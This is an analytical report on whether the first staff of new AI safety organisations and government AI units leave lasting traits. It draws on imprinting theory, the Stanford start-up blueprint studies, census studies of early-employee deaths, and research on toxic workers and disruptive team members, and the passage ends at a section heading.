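# How the first staff shape new AI safety organisations and government AI units

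## What a founder effect is, and why new AI bodies may be prone to it

A founder effect in an organisation is a lasting trait that comes from who happened to be in its first team. That team includes the founders and the early hires, meaning non-founders who join in the first year or among the first ten to twenty staff. For example, a research group might still settle disagreements by long written memo ten years on because two of its first five members liked to work that way, even though nobody now on the staff ever met them. If the group wrote memos because its main funder asked for them, that would not be a founder effect.

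These organisations work on AI safety, which means keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some are nonprofit research groups. Others are government units that test AI models or enforce rules on the companies that make them. Britain, the United States and the European Union have each set up such a unit since 2023. Nearly everyone who shaped a body this young is still there or left recently, so a founder effect is hard to confirm even where it is easy to suspect.

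### From herons to organisations

The term "founder effect" comes from population biology. In 1942 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr wrote that when a few animals start a new, isolated population, they bring only a small part of the parent population's variety with them. His example, which Tyler reproduces in *The Real Founder Effect*, was the reef heron. Over most of its range, 10 to 30 percent of the birds are white and the rest are gray. In New Zealand and the Marquesas, at the edge of the range, all of them are gray, while on the Tuamotu Islands half are white. Mayr thought these differences were very likely due to which birds had arrived first.

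In his later definition (1963), quoted in Plutynski's *Speciation Post Synthesis*, the new population has only the founders' genes "until they are replenished by subsequent mutation or by immigration". This limit matters for organisations because hiring is their equivalent of immigration, and a growing organisation keeps hiring.

Founders may also be an unusual sample. Tyler points out that animals which cross a barrier before any others of their species are probably stronger than average, and people who join an AI safety group before it has secure funding are not a random sample of their field either. *Variable jackpot individuals provide most alleles for repeated, rapid adaptation to freshwater*, a study of stickleback fish in three lakes, reports that a small subset of the founding fish supplied most of the gene variants that suited fresh water. Selection as well as chance probably thinned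 out the rest. Similarly, a first team's habit may spread because it works, in which case a different first team might well have ended up with it too. A founder effect in the strict sense requires that different founders would have led to a different trait.

Mayr also made the bolder claim that founding events cause a "genetic revolution" in a population and so produce new species, but later experiments and models mostly did not support it. Mayr's influence on his own field is a better analogy for organisations than his birds are. Plutynski treats him and Theodosius Dobzhansky as founders of modern research on how species arise. For decades, their definition of a species narrowed the questions that researchers asked. Their influence weakened as new evidence and theory overturned many of Mayr's commitments, and much of that work came from scientists whom the two men had taught.

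Researchers who study organisations have their own word, imprinting, for traits that an organisation takes on at its founding and keeps after the founding conditions have gone. The idea goes back to a 1965 essay by the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who observed that organisations of one era tend to share a form and to keep it long afterwards. In 2013 Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik gave the definition that most later work uses. It has three conditions:

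- a short sensitive period, when the organisation is unusually open to influence
- a mark, meaning characteristics that reflect prominent features of the surroundings at that time
- persistence of those characteristics even when the surroundings later change a great deal

The imprints Stinchcombe described come from the period in which an organisation is founded, whereas a founder effect comes from particular people. A government AI unit that opened in late 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, would have been partly shaped by that moment whoever it had hired. So evidence of imprinting does not by itself show that the first staff mattered. *What's Past Is Prologue*, a review of 119 studies, also argues that existing theory and evidence have blurred what imprints are, where they come from and how they work.

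### The arithmetic of share

One person is 20% of a team of five and 0.4% of a team of 250. An early member's position looks even stronger if we count working relationships instead of people. A team of five has ten pairs, and each person belongs to four of them, or 40%. A team of 250 has 31,125 pairs, and each person belongs to 0.8% of them.

Small teams are also more likely to be lopsided by chance. Suppose one in five AI safety specialists has worked in government. If a new group picks five specialists at random, the chance that none has government experience is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. With twenty picks, it falls to about 1%.

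The first staff's share of an organisation shrinks as it grows, though. Once a team of five has grown to 250, the original five make up at most 2% of it. Their large early share can therefore produce a lasting trait only if newcomers adopt that trait.

A rough model shows how much depends on that. Let *e* be the gap between how common a trait is in the team and how common it is among the people the team could hire. Each time the team doubles, let the newcomers show a fraction *c* of that gap, either because the insiders chose people like themselves or because the newcomers learned the habit on arrival. After one doubling the gap is

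$$e' = e \cdot \frac{1 + c}{2}$$

Growing from five to 250 staff takes about 5.6 doublings. With no copying (*c* = 0), 2% of the original gap survives. About 20% survives when *c* is 0.5, and about 55% when it is 0.8. The model ignores departures and holds *c* constant, so it probably overstates the founder effect. Still, the results suggest looking at how newcomers come to resemble the people already there.

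### Culture, hiring and reputation

The most familiar route is working culture, which covers how staff divide up work, how they disagree and what they regard as finished. There is a founder effect here only if people who never worked with the first team still do things its way when they could do otherwise.

The best description of how that might happen comes from Zeiss, the German maker of optical instruments. *Mechanisms of organizational imprinting* (Becker, 2025) uses the company's archives to follow it from 1846 to 1990. The ideas of the founder and his business partner about how to run a firm became lasting features of the company through early decisions, teaching, personal example and formal rules. A written rule can outlive everyone who remembers the reason for it, while a practice passed on by personal example needs an unbroken chain of people who saw someone do it. The partner's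 influence suggests that people besides the founder can shape an organisation, but a partner has far more authority than a fifth employee.

Bryant (2014) proposes that imprints form through a founding team's shared memory, which includes a common recollection of its history and a sense of who in the team knows what. The model is theoretical, but it implies a testable prediction that a team which loses most of its first members at once should lose more of its character than a team which loses them one at a time.

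The hiring bar is the standard a candidate must meet to get an offer, as interviewers apply it in practice. It persists if later interviewers accept and reject the same sort of candidate as the first interviewers would have, after the first interviewers have stopped interviewing. New interviewers might learn the standard by sitting in on interviews, or inherit it through test exercises and scoring notes. Referrals can also pass it on, since staff tend to recommend people they have worked with. The effect of referrals compounds because each group of recruits helps to choose the next, and a slip in the standard would compound in the same way.

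Outside reputation works differently because it consists of what people outside the organisation believe. Candidates decide whether to apply, funders whether to provide money, and AI companies whether to share access to their models, partly based on what they believe about the staff. A founder effect through reputation would mean that beliefs about the first team still influence these decisions after that team has left. Published work can sustain such beliefs, and so can personal networks, which Bryant lists among the things that typically persist from a founding, alongside structure, culture, identity and routines. Nobody inside the organisation needs to learn anything for the beliefs to persist, and they can be out of date.

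### What else could explain a lasting trait

A trait can last for decades without owing anything to the early hires, often because the founder never left. If the same director has approved every offer for fifteen years, a steady hiring bar is evidence of the director's continuing control, and only the director's departure can test whether the bar lasts without them. *Imprinting beyond the founding phase (2020)* followed a social venture whose founders left soon after starting it. Staff kept the original imprint going from below, the venture went through a second round of imprinting after the founding period, and the imprint's role and form changed over time. That is one venture, but it suggests that a founder effect can survive the founder's exit, and that the surviving trait may not look much like the original.

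Money and law can also preserve a trait. An institute with a legal duty to test AI models will go on testing them whoever works there, and a group with a ten-year grant for one line of research will probably keep to it. To separate the effect of a budget or mandate from the effect of the people, it helps to find a time when only one of them changed, such as a mass departure under an unchanged mandate or a new mandate given to the same staff.

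Hindsight bias is harder to correct for. Once an organisation has succeeded, people look back at its first ten staff, find them remarkable, and credit them with the success. People rarely write histories of organisations that failed, even when their first ten staff were just as remarkable. Even without that bias, able people may choose the ventures with the best ideas, so the idea may explain both the strong first team and the later success.

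*Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) gets around this last problem by comparing roughly 25,000 American start-ups that lost a member of the initial team to an early death with closely matched start-ups that did not. Losing an "early joiner", a non-founder employee from the first year, cut both employment and revenue by about 6%, and the drop was still there ten years later. Firms that lost someone who had joined in the second year recovered within two to three years.

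This is strong evidence that early hires matter, but weaker evidence for a founder effect, which requires a trait that stays after those people leave. In one way it is evidence against a founder effect, because if the early joiners' know-how had passed into rules or to their colleagues, their firms should have recovered too. The finding shows that the firms depended on particular people. A Stanford study of Silicon Valley start-ups set out to trace something closer to a lasting trait.

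### Nonprofits and government units

AI safety nonprofits typically depend on grants, and most of the grant money comes from a few funders. The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave roughly $566 million in 2025, of which $409 million, or 72%, came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). For 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to give $1 billion of about $1.85 billion, or 54%. These shares are approximate, because many of the figures are best guesses and some money is listed twice. One recipient, the research group Epoch AI, records a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 on its *Funders* page. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* likens the funder's position in some fields to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer, though it notes that AI safety has several other funders.

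The supply of people is also small. In 2025, about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety in organisations devoted to it, though that is probably an undercount. Most of those organisations had ten staff or fewer. If a group stays at ten, each person remains 10% of it because growth doesn't dilute their share.

These conditions should especially strengthen the reputation route. Manifund notes that Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research rather than applications, and at least two of the other large funders don't take unsolicited requests or rarely answer them. A new group therefore depends on what a handful of grantmakers already think of its people. A nonprofit is also mostly free to write its own hiring rules, so its first interviewers have real discretion.

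Other features of new AI bodies weaken the case for a founder effect. A dominant funder can shape a group's agenda more than any early hire does. Groups that all recruit from the same small pool may share habits common to the whole field, which an observer could easily mistake for the influence of one group's first team. Fast growth would also dilute a first team's influence, and funding for such growth is now available. Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched in September 2026 to find founders for new AI safety organisations, offers from $200,000 for a group at its very start to more than $200 million for one ready to expand.

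A government AI unit sits inside a host institution, a ministry or agency whose pay and hiring rules it must follow. (Some nonprofits also have a host, when they belong to a university.) Civil service rules usually require fixed salary bands, written criteria and formal competitions for posts. The unit answers to ministers or, in the United States, to political appointees, who can change its leaders, purpose or name.

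The first technical staff may matter a lot in a new AI unit, because its host organisation often has nobody else who knows how to test an advanced AI model. These staff decide what counts as a competent test, and AI companies and potential recruits judge the unit by them. If well-known researchers accept a government salary, others may follow.

The first staff only partly control hiring standards. Salary bands can deter the candidates they would have chosen, and slow vetting can cause those candidates to drop out. A change of government can also undo in a few weeks what the first staff built over two years. Because the mandates of government units change often and publicly, it is easier to distinguish a founder effect from the effect of a mandate in these units than in nonprofits.

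## Studies of start-ups: do founding choices and first employees leave a lasting mark?

In 1994 two Stanford professors, James Baron and Michael Hannan, began to study how young technology firms in Silicon Valley set up their relations with staff. Their team on the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies asked founders directly about their founding ideas, which researchers often have to infer from what a company later became. The team compared the founders' answers with those of the current chief executives and followed the firms until 2001. The project's papers are mainly about founders. The best evidence on early hires comes from the American census data that Choi and colleagues used.

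### Five employment blueprints

The Stanford team chose firms in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors, and medical and biological technology. Each had to have at least ten employees and be no more than about ten years old. In the first round, the team wrote to 250 firms, and 109 agreed to take part. Later rounds brought the sample to 173. The typical firm was six years old at the first visit.

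An employment blueprint is a founder's model of why people stay, how work is coordinated and whom to select. Burton (2001), in *The Company They Keep*, describes how the team tried to capture it. Interviewers talked to a founder for about an hour, first about how the firm had started and how the team had come together. They then asked whether the founder had had "an organizational model or blueprint in mind". The current chief executive answered a parallel question about the present. Two senior researchers separately coded the transcripts on three dimensions:

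- attachment, or why people stay: love of the company, interesting work, or money
- selection: skills for the task at hand, long-term potential, or cultural fit
- coordination: peers and shared culture, professional norms, formal procedures, or direct oversight by the boss

These options allow 36 combinations, but 57% of founders fell into just five of them.

| Blueprint | Why people stay | Whom to select | How work is coordinated | Share of founders |
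|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Work | Skills | Peers and culture | 32.5% |
| Star | Work | Potential | Professional norms | 8.4% |
| Commitment | Love | Fit | Peers and culture | 7.1% |
| Bureaucracy | Work | Skills | Formal procedures | 5.2% |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct oversight | 3.9% |

Nearly all the other founders were one dimension away from at least one of the five.

The engineering share is probably inflated, because when a founder gave no clear priority, the coders entered work, skills and peer control, which together make up the engineering blueprint. The typology came from the interviews rather than from a prior theory, and it changed as the sample grew. In *The Road Taken*, Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996) had found four types among the first 100 firms, including one they called "factory". The coders also recorded what founders had believed in, which might differ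 from what the founders did.

Some of the variation came from the industry rather than the individual founder. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) report in *Labor Pains* that 42% of the firms in medical technology or research started with a star blueprint, against less than 2% of the others. The star blueprint resembles the way universities run science, and many of these founders had come from universities. If almost any group of biologists would have set up a star firm, the blueprint isn't strictly a founder effect.

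### How long the blueprints lasted

About half the firms had changed their blueprint on at least one dimension by the first visit. Change was much more common where the founder no longer ran the firm. Among the companies for which Baron and colleagues had data on staff departures, 57% of those still led by a founder had kept their blueprint intact, compared with 23% of those led by someone else.

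A complete blueprint outlasted the founder's time in charge in roughly a quarter of cases. The gap between founder-led firms and those with a new chief executive may be partly an artefact. In a founder-led firm, the same person could be describing both the original blueprint and the current one, and people tend to give consistent accounts. A new chief executive may describe much the same practice in different words.

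It's hard to tell which blueprints last longest. *Inertia and Change in the Early Years* reported that the star and commitment blueprints were less stable than the engineering and factory ones in the first 100 firms. In the larger sample, commitment was among the most stable, since 7 of the 11 firms that began with it still had it. With so few firms of each type, two or three companies can reverse the ranking.

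The original blueprint still helped to predict which personnel policies a firm adopted, when it adopted them, and how soon it appointed a full-time human resources manager. *Building the iron cage* (1999) found that the founder's original blueprint also strongly predicted how much managerial and administrative overhead a firm had when the researchers visited, while the current chief executive's blueprint did not.

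This is the closest the Stanford work comes to a founder effect. It also makes it somewhat less likely that founders had unconsciously adjusted their recollections to fit the company they now saw, because the current chief executive's account should then have matched the company at least as well. A likely explanation is that a firm which starts out relying on its staff to supervise one another hires few managers, and a later change in its leaders' philosophy does not quickly change that number. But many of these founders still ran their firms, and in those cases the result may reflect their continuing control.

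### Staff losses after a change of blueprint

If staff have joined on the strength of one blueprint, changing it should drive some of them out. Baron and colleagues tested this with annual turnover figures for 1991 to 1995, which 101 firms supplied. On average, about 13% of staff left each year. The simplest version of their model relates turnover *T*, in percent, to the number of dimensions *d* on which the blueprint had changed:

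$$\sqrt{T} = 2.594 + 0.660\,d$$

With no change, the model predicts turnover of about 6.7% a year. With a change on all three dimensions, it predicts about 20.9%, or about 14 percentage points more. The paper reports a difference of only 3.92 points because it mistakenly squares the difference between the square roots of the two rates instead of subtracting one rate from the other. If the rates stayed constant, 76% of a group of employees would still be there after four years at a firm with no change, compared with 39% at a firm that changed on all three dimensions.

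The coefficient changed little, to 0.644, when the researchers controlled for firm size, age, industry, venture capital and changes of leadership. A new chief executive had no clear effect on turnover once the model included the change of blueprint. Staff seem to have left more because the terms of working there had changed than because a particular leader had gone.

The people who left were probably those who had been there longest. The researchers had no list of leavers, so they looked at how long the remaining staff had been with the firm. For each dimension that had changed, the share of staff with five or more years' service was about 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share with six months or less was about 5.1 points higher. This held after they allowed for recent turnover. It fits better with long-serving staff leaving because they were disenchanted than with new recruits leaving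 quickly because they had arrived with the wrong expectations. Baron and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory.

A more basic problem with the turnover results is that the team knew whether a blueprint had changed by 1994 or 1995, but not when. Some firms may have changed their blueprint because too many people were leaving. The researchers reasonably reply that interviewees often described changes of culture as divisive and never as a response to high turnover. That makes reverse causation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

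### Checking "three times more likely to fail"

The project's best-known finding is that firms were three times more likely to fail if they altered the founder's blueprint, as Rigoglioso (2007) put it in an article for Stanford's business school. The underlying study, *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), followed 154 of the firms until June 2001, by which time 28 had failed. Firms counted as failures if they had closed, vanished without trace, or sold themselves in circumstances that press reports treated as a defeat.

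They estimated the hazard of failure, which is the rate at which surviving firms fail in a given month. They also separated the effect of changing the blueprint from that of appointing an outsider as chief executive. The ranges below follow from their published coefficients and test statistics.

| Change since founding | Hazard, relative to firms with neither change | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
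| New blueprint only | 3.3 times | 1.2 to 9 |
| Outside chief executive only | 0.9 times | 0.2 to 5 |
| Both | 3.1 times | 1.0 to 9 |

"Three times" is therefore a fair report of the central estimate, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from slightly above one to about nine. The table also only weakly supports the claim that changing the blueprint is more dangerous than bringing in an outsider. Only 18 firms had an outside chief executive and an unchanged blueprint, and the data are consistent with their hazard having tripled too.

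This study handles timing better than the turnover study, because the researchers recorded the blueprints before the failures. Firms already in difficulty may still have been more inclined to change their blueprints. Rigoglioso mentions interviews in which founders and chief executives described tightening control over staff under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short. Hannan and colleagues adjusted for revenue and venture capital, but they found no revenue figure for 32% of the monthly records and entered zero for those months, so their measure of financial trouble was rough.

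Two other claims in Rigoglioso's article are less well supported. The article says that bureaucratic and autocratic firms failed most often. In the paper, the estimated hazard of failure was higher for autocracies than for engineering firms and lower for bureaucracies, but neither difference was statistically clear. The article also says that firms which changed their blueprint had stock valuations nearly six times lower. Hannan and colleagues got this figure by compounding a 5% monthly difference over three years. However, their model has a coefficient of 0.98 on the previous month's (logged) value, so part of each month's loss fades. Allowing for this, the ratio after three years is about 3.6.

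Changing the blueprint had no clear effect on whether a firm went public. Of 119 firms that were still private when they entered the sample, 42 went public. Firms that had begun with a commitment blueprint went public at about three times the rate of comparable firms that had begun with an engineering blueprint.

None of the 11 commitment firms failed, but this is suggestive at best. In a sample where 18% of firms failed, 11 firms picked at random would all survive about one time in nine. I would not advise a new organisation to copy the commitment blueprint because of this result.

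### How a first team shapes later appointments

Besides the founder's intended blueprint, the mix of people in the first team can shape what follows, even if nobody planned it. *Founding the Future* (Beckman and Burton, 2008) compares two accounts of how a young firm acquires its senior managers. On the life-cycle account, firms at the same stage of growth need much the same executives, so early differences between firms should fade. On the path-dependent account, each firm's starting point limits where it can go next.

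Their evidence favoured the path-dependent account. The founding team's previous experience in functions such as finance or marketing predicted the backgrounds of later top managers, and the way the firm first divided up those functions predicted its later structure. Teams with a narrow range of experience had trouble adding expertise they lacked.

A first team's character could plausibly survive growth this way, for several reasons. Founders may know few people outside their own field, or may be poor judges of specialists whose work they have never done. Good candidates may also avoid a firm where no one else does their kind of work. An AI safety group made up entirely of machine learning researchers could face all of these difficulties when hiring its first head of operations or policy.

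The finding is still a correlation. A firm whose product depends on difficult engineering may need engineers at the top at the start and ten years later, whoever founded it.

### What happens when an early employee dies

Choi and colleagues get closer to cause and effect by studying deaths, which mostly have nothing to do with a firm's prospects. They used payroll and tax records for American start-ups founded between 1990 and 2015 to find firms where a member of the first-year team had died at 60 or younger, while still working there, within the firm's first six years.

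Each firm and its match had to have the same founding year, detailed industry, state and legal form, and a similar number and average age of first-year staff still working there. The two groups followed similar paths before the death, which supports the assumption that they would have continued to do so without it.

Payroll records do not show who founded a company, so for corporations the researchers counted the three best-paid people in the first year as founders, provided they were there from the first quarter. For businesses with a sole owner, they counted the owner and the two best-paid employees. They called everyone else on the first year's payroll an "early joiner".

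A well-paid research lead who joined two founders in the first month would count as a founder in this study, while a part-time receptionist would count as an early joiner. The early-joiner figures therefore probably understate the importance of a senior early hire.

Firms that close pose another difficulty, since dropping them would hide the worst outcomes. The researchers measured the change in a firm's size *Y* since the year of the death as

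$$g = \frac{Y_t - Y_0}{\tfrac{1}{2}(Y_t + Y_0)}$$

which equals −2 for a firm that has closed. Converted into ordinary percentages, the average effects over the following five years were these:

| Who died | Extra chance that the firm had closed after five years | Employment, counting closures | Revenue, counting closures | Employment in surviving firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 24 percentage points | −25% | −29% | −7% |
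| Early joiner | 4 percentage points | −6% | −6% | −3.5% |

Much of the difference between the effects of losing a founder and losing an early joiner comes from firms closing. Nearly all the extra closures after a founder's death happened within a year. Among firms that survived, losing an early joiner reduced employment about half as much as losing a founder.

Firms recovered from losing a second-year joiner. This is all the more striking because the second-year group can include senior recruits, while the early-joiner group leaves out the best-paid people of the first year.

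The firms had 16 employees on average when the death occurred, so a 6% gap is about one job, roughly the gap we would see if the average firm had never filled the post. The gap could also last ten years without the firm lacking some piece of knowledge all that time, because a firm that shrinks by 6% and then grows at the same rate as its twin stays 6% smaller. That can't be the whole explanation, though, since firms that lost a second-year joiner did catch up.

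Choi and colleagues think the early joiners carried "organization capital", meaning a firm's own routines, norms and unwritten know-how. Some of their other comparisons fit this explanation. Losing an early joiner cut employment by about 10% where five or fewer of the first-year team were still active, against less than 3% in larger teams. The loss also did more damage in industries with more graduates, and in firms that mainly sold to other businesses, where relationships with particular customers matter more.

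Other comparisons fit less well. High-tech firms suffered no more than others, and it made no clear difference whether the person who died had previously worked in a related industry. Losing an early joiner also had a larger effect in firms aged 6 to 11 years (about 10%) than in younger ones (about 6%). Early joiners may become more valuable as their routines spread through the firm. But lower-paid early joiners tend to leave first, so those who remain after six years may simply have been more capable from the start.

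### Newer evidence on founders and managers

Several recent studies bear on the Stanford conclusions, although none of them measures employment blueprints and so none is a direct replication.

In *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, a 2026 working paper, Kim and Kim also used premature deaths in American census data. They found that losing a founder significantly increased departures among the remaining staff, especially in older and larger start-ups and among employees who had worked alongside the founder for longer. This resembles the old-guard losses in the Stanford data, and the method is much better. It fits less well with the Stanford finding that a change of leader by itself had little effect on turnover. J. Daniel Kim also worked on the early-joiner study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

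*Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, which also uses premature deaths, reports that start-ups became less likely to change after losing a founder, particularly in a recession. This makes it harder to reconcile the earlier results by supposing that a founder's death changes how the firm operates and that this change drives people out. The paper's explanation is that founders can bring together the resources that a change requires. If so, a trait may persist after the founder has gone because nobody remaining has the authority to alter it, and not because the staff have come to believe in it.

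Deaths are also unusual departures. Most people who leave a start-up go to another job, often after giving notice, and can still answer questions from former colleagues. Wang (2019), in *Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance*, studied ordinary departures from young British firms. To separate cause from effect, Wang used a policy that supported businesses in certain areas, which gave managers at nearby firms better outside options. Losing a senior manager still significantly harmed performance. This suggests that grief and the lack of a handover do not fully explain the results of the death studies, at least for senior people.

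### How far this applies to AI safety bodies

These start-ups are a good comparison in some respects. Much like a young AI safety group, they were small and depended on scarce technical staff who could easily find work elsewhere. The larger effects in small teams and graduate-heavy industries suggest that early hires matter more in such a group than in the average start-up.

The Stanford sample has limits as a guide to AI safety organisations. Its firms all came from one region, and its interviews date from the 1990s. Baron and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that their five blueprints exist outside that population. The ten-employee minimum would also have excluded many AI safety groups. The sample omits firms that collapsed before the researchers arrived, so the project could not have detected whether some blueprints tend to destroy companies in their first two years. The census study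 largely avoids this problem because it follows firms from their first payroll.

Both bodies of work measure commercial outcomes such as employment and revenue, which don't show whether a safety group's experiments are sound or whether governments and the public trust its findings. A company that loses a key employee may lose customers and then have to cut jobs, but a nonprofit with a three-year grant can refill the post and keep the same headcount even if its research becomes much worse. A safety group that stays small on purpose would look unsuccessful in the census data.

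Haveman and Khaire (2004), in *Survival beyond succession?*, noted that earlier research disagreed about whether replacing a founder harms an organisation, and proposed that the effect depends partly on the founder's ideological zeal. Many AI safety groups have founders with strong convictions about the dangers of AI, so an average across restaurants, builders and software firms may not predict well what happens when one of these founders leaves.

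Government units differ most, because their host institutions impose much of the blueprint. Hiring academic researchers into such a unit looks rather like turning a star firm into a bureaucracy. In the Stanford data, that change was associated with especially high turnover, but only one firm with usable figures had changed in this way. Firms that had been bureaucracies from the start and stayed that way kept their staff about as well as any other type. Baron and colleagues suspected that the founders of these firms had hired people prepared for a more formal organisation. A government unit might get a similar benefit by telling its first recruits frankly what rules they will work under.

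## What one bad hire costs a small team

Choi and colleagues estimated what a start-up loses when a useful early hire dies. New organisations also worry about making an early hire they should never have taken on. A bad hire here means a person whose poor performance or conduct leaves the organisation worse off than if the post were empty. This excludes someone who does half a normal job without causing trouble, because the organisation still gets more done than it would with the post empty.

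### Why team size matters

In an invented example, each member of staff normally produces one unit of work a year. A bad hire produces nothing and cuts the output of four close colleagues by 10% each, so the organisation loses 1 + (4 × 0.1) = 1.4 units. That is 28% of the normal output of a team of five, but 1.4% for an organisation of 100.

Most of this loss comes from one job not getting done, which would also happen if the post were empty. An empty post costs the team of five 20% of its output, so the bad hire does 8 points of extra damage. More generally, suppose a person produces *q* units and reduces the output of each of *k* close colleagues by a fraction *d*. Ignoring salary, the organisation would do better with an empty post if

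$$q < k\,d$$

In the example the threshold is 0.4, so anyone who does at least 40% of a normal job is worth having. If the colleagues lose only 2% each, the threshold falls to 0.08, and almost anyone who does some useful work is better than an empty post. A researcher's *q* can also be negative, for instance if colleagues spend months building on an unsound result.

The 10% is a guess, and a lot depends on it. There is some evidence about how much one person can lower the performance of the people nearby, but little of it is about research staff.

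### Toxic workers in service jobs

The best-known figures come from *Toxic Workers* (Housman and Minor, 2015), a Harvard Business School working paper that used records on more than 50,000 workers at 11 firms. All of them were hourly staff in front-line service jobs, according to HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers, and the data included tests they had taken as job applicants. The paper counted a worker as toxic if the firm had dismissed them for a serious breach of company policy. SIOE's *Bad apples and barrels* quotes the paper's examples, which include sexual harassment, workplace violence, fraud and falsifying documents.

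This definition has the advantage of not depending on anyone's opinion of a colleague. But it leaves out people who behaved badly and were never caught, and people who were just bad at the job, so it misses many of the people a small research group would call bad hires.

Housman and Minor estimated that avoiding one toxic worker saves a firm $12,489, while a worker in the top 1% for productivity brings in $5,303 more than an average one. Zillman (2015) explains in *Don't Focus on Hiring a Superstar. Just Avoid Toxic Workers* that the first figure is the cost of replacing colleagues who quit because of the toxic worker. It excludes lawsuits, fines and lower morale, so the full cost could be much higher.

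The comparison is slightly uneven because the toxic worker's figure counts only effects on other people, while the star's counts only the star's own extra work. If stars also make their colleagues better, the gap is smaller than it looks. The conclusion that avoiding toxic workers is more profitable also assumes that avoiding them costs no more than finding and keeping a star.

The $12,489 applies to a worker who is certain to turn out toxic, and no employer knows that in advance. A check that lowers the risk by one percentage point would save about $125 per hire.

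Three traits in the applicants' tests predicted dismissal for misconduct: overconfidence, high self-regard with little concern for others, and a professed belief that people should always follow the rules. In Harvard Gazette's *Beware of those toxic co-workers* (2015), Minor calls the last counterintuitive. Applicants who said you sometimes have to break the rules to do a good job were less likely to be fired for breaking them. Perhaps some of those who said people should always follow the rules were saying what they thought the employer wanted to hear.

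These predictors are weak. Jobomas' *It's better to avoid a toxic employee than hire a superstar* puts the increase in risk at roughly 15% for overconfidence (per standard deviation), 22% for self-regard and 25% for the belief about rules. If 4 in 100 applicants would otherwise be dismissed for misconduct, a 25% increase makes that 5 in 100. An employer who rejected everyone with that belief about rules would turn away 95 harmless people for every 5 toxic ones.

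The study also found signs that toxic behaviour spreads, as people who had worked near toxic colleagues were more likely to be fired for misconduct later. SBS's *Beware the rule-following co-worker, Harvard study warns* adds that the "density" of toxic workers around a person influenced whether that person became one. Managers could also explain these patterns, since a lax manager might allow more misconduct across a team and a strict one might fire more people for it.

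Toxic workers also tended to be more productive than average, though Palmquist notes in *One Bad Apple Spoils the Company* that they did more work but not better work. Minor thinks this is why managers overlook their behaviour. By the rule above, someone who produces 1.1 units is a bad hire only if four close colleagues each lose more than 27% of their output, or if some of them leave. Those are large losses, but a director who looks mainly at the person's own results may not notice them.

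### How one person can affect a group

Felps, Mitchell and Byington (2006), in *How, When, and Why Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, look at ordinary bad behaviour instead of sackable offences. Their paper is a review of earlier studies with a model built on top. They define a negative group member as someone who persistently does at least one of three things:

- withholds effort and lets others do the work
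- expresses a negative mood or attitude, such as pessimism or irritation
- breaks norms of respect, for example by mocking or publicly embarrassing people

In the model, colleagues first try to change the person's behaviour. If this fails, they try to get rid of the person or at least work around them. The group suffers badly only when neither is possible, because people then start to protect themselves. Some lose their temper or take quiet revenge, and others do less work or withdraw. These reactions spread to people who had no quarrel with the original offender.

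Colleagues are stuck like this when the difficult person has power over them, which can come from rank, connections or knowledge that nobody else has. Such knowledge seems an especially likely source of power in a very small organisation. If only one person in a team of five knows how to run the experiments, the other four can't easily push that person out.

Much of the evidence that Felps and colleagues cite concerns the personality of a team's lowest-scoring member. Barrick and colleagues (1998) studied 51 manufacturing teams and found that the score of the least agreeable member correlated with conflict at −0.51 and with team performance at 0.32. For the least conscientious member, the correlation with performance was 0.34. The two correlations with performance each account for only 10 to 12% of the variation between teams.

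A laboratory study by Camacho and Paulus (1995) shows the asymmetry more clearly. Groups of four socially calm people produced 85.5 ideas on average, and groups of four anxious people produced 45.8. If each person had added their own share, groups with two of each would have produced about 66 ideas, but they produced 53.2, much closer to the anxious groups. Some other evidence does not show this asymmetry. In an experiment by Barsade (2002), bad moods did not spread through groups more completely than good ones.

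Felps and colleagues exclude two kinds of people. One is the willing colleague who lacks ability, because teammates tend to sympathise and help. The other is the dissenter, because groups often look for someone to blame after a failure, and a person who disagreed with everyone is an easy target. In an AI safety organisation, a researcher who keeps insisting that a test is flawed may be doing what the job requires. Before deciding that such a person is a bad hire, a director should check whether the objections are correct.

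Negative members may be rare, but the chance of hiring at least one rises as a team grows. Felps and colleagues use a rate of 2% as an example. At that rate, the chance is 18% over the first ten hires and 33% over the first twenty.

### The experiment with a planted actor

Many popular accounts of bad apples rest on an experiment in which Felps put an actor into small groups. This American Life's *Ruining It for the Rest of Us*, a radio programme, describes the actor playing a jerk, a slacker or a depressive, and reports that within 45 minutes the rest of the group had begun to behave the same way. Coding Horror's *The Bad Apple*, a blogger's summary of the broadcast, adds that the groups had four students each and made management decisions, with $100 for every member of the best team. Groups with the actor did 30 to 40% worse than the others. One group did well anyway, thanks to a diplomat's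 son who asked questions, drew everyone in and defused the conflicts.

The experiment is poorly documented. Alabama State Bar's *Is One Bad Apple Too Many* credits it to the 2006 review, but the review only suggests planting an actor in future research. University of Washington's *Rotten to the core* (2007), the press release for the review, describes an analysis of about two dozen published studies and a follow-up survey but doesn't mention an actor. UNSW's *Associate Professor Will Felps* lists his publications from 2006 to 2023, and none of the titles suggests this experiment. Felps's 2007 doctoral thesis may contain a full account.

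The experiment very likely took place, since Felps described it on air. Penguin's *How to deal with negative people at work* (2018) gives the number of groups as 40. But the popular accounts omit how many groups had each type of actor, how Felps scored the decisions and how much the scores varied, so readers can't judge from them how reliable the 30 to 40% figure is.

Part of the 30 to 40% shortfall may come from having fewer people working. Groups with the actor had three people trying to do the task, while comparison groups had four. If output depended only on the number of people working, three would produce 25% less than four even if the actor had no effect on them. A total shortfall of 30 to 40% would then mean that the three real students each did about 7 to 20% less than normal. Scores for management decisions probably don't scale so neatly with headcount, but the 10% in the example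 above falls within that range.

### What happened among supermarket cashiers

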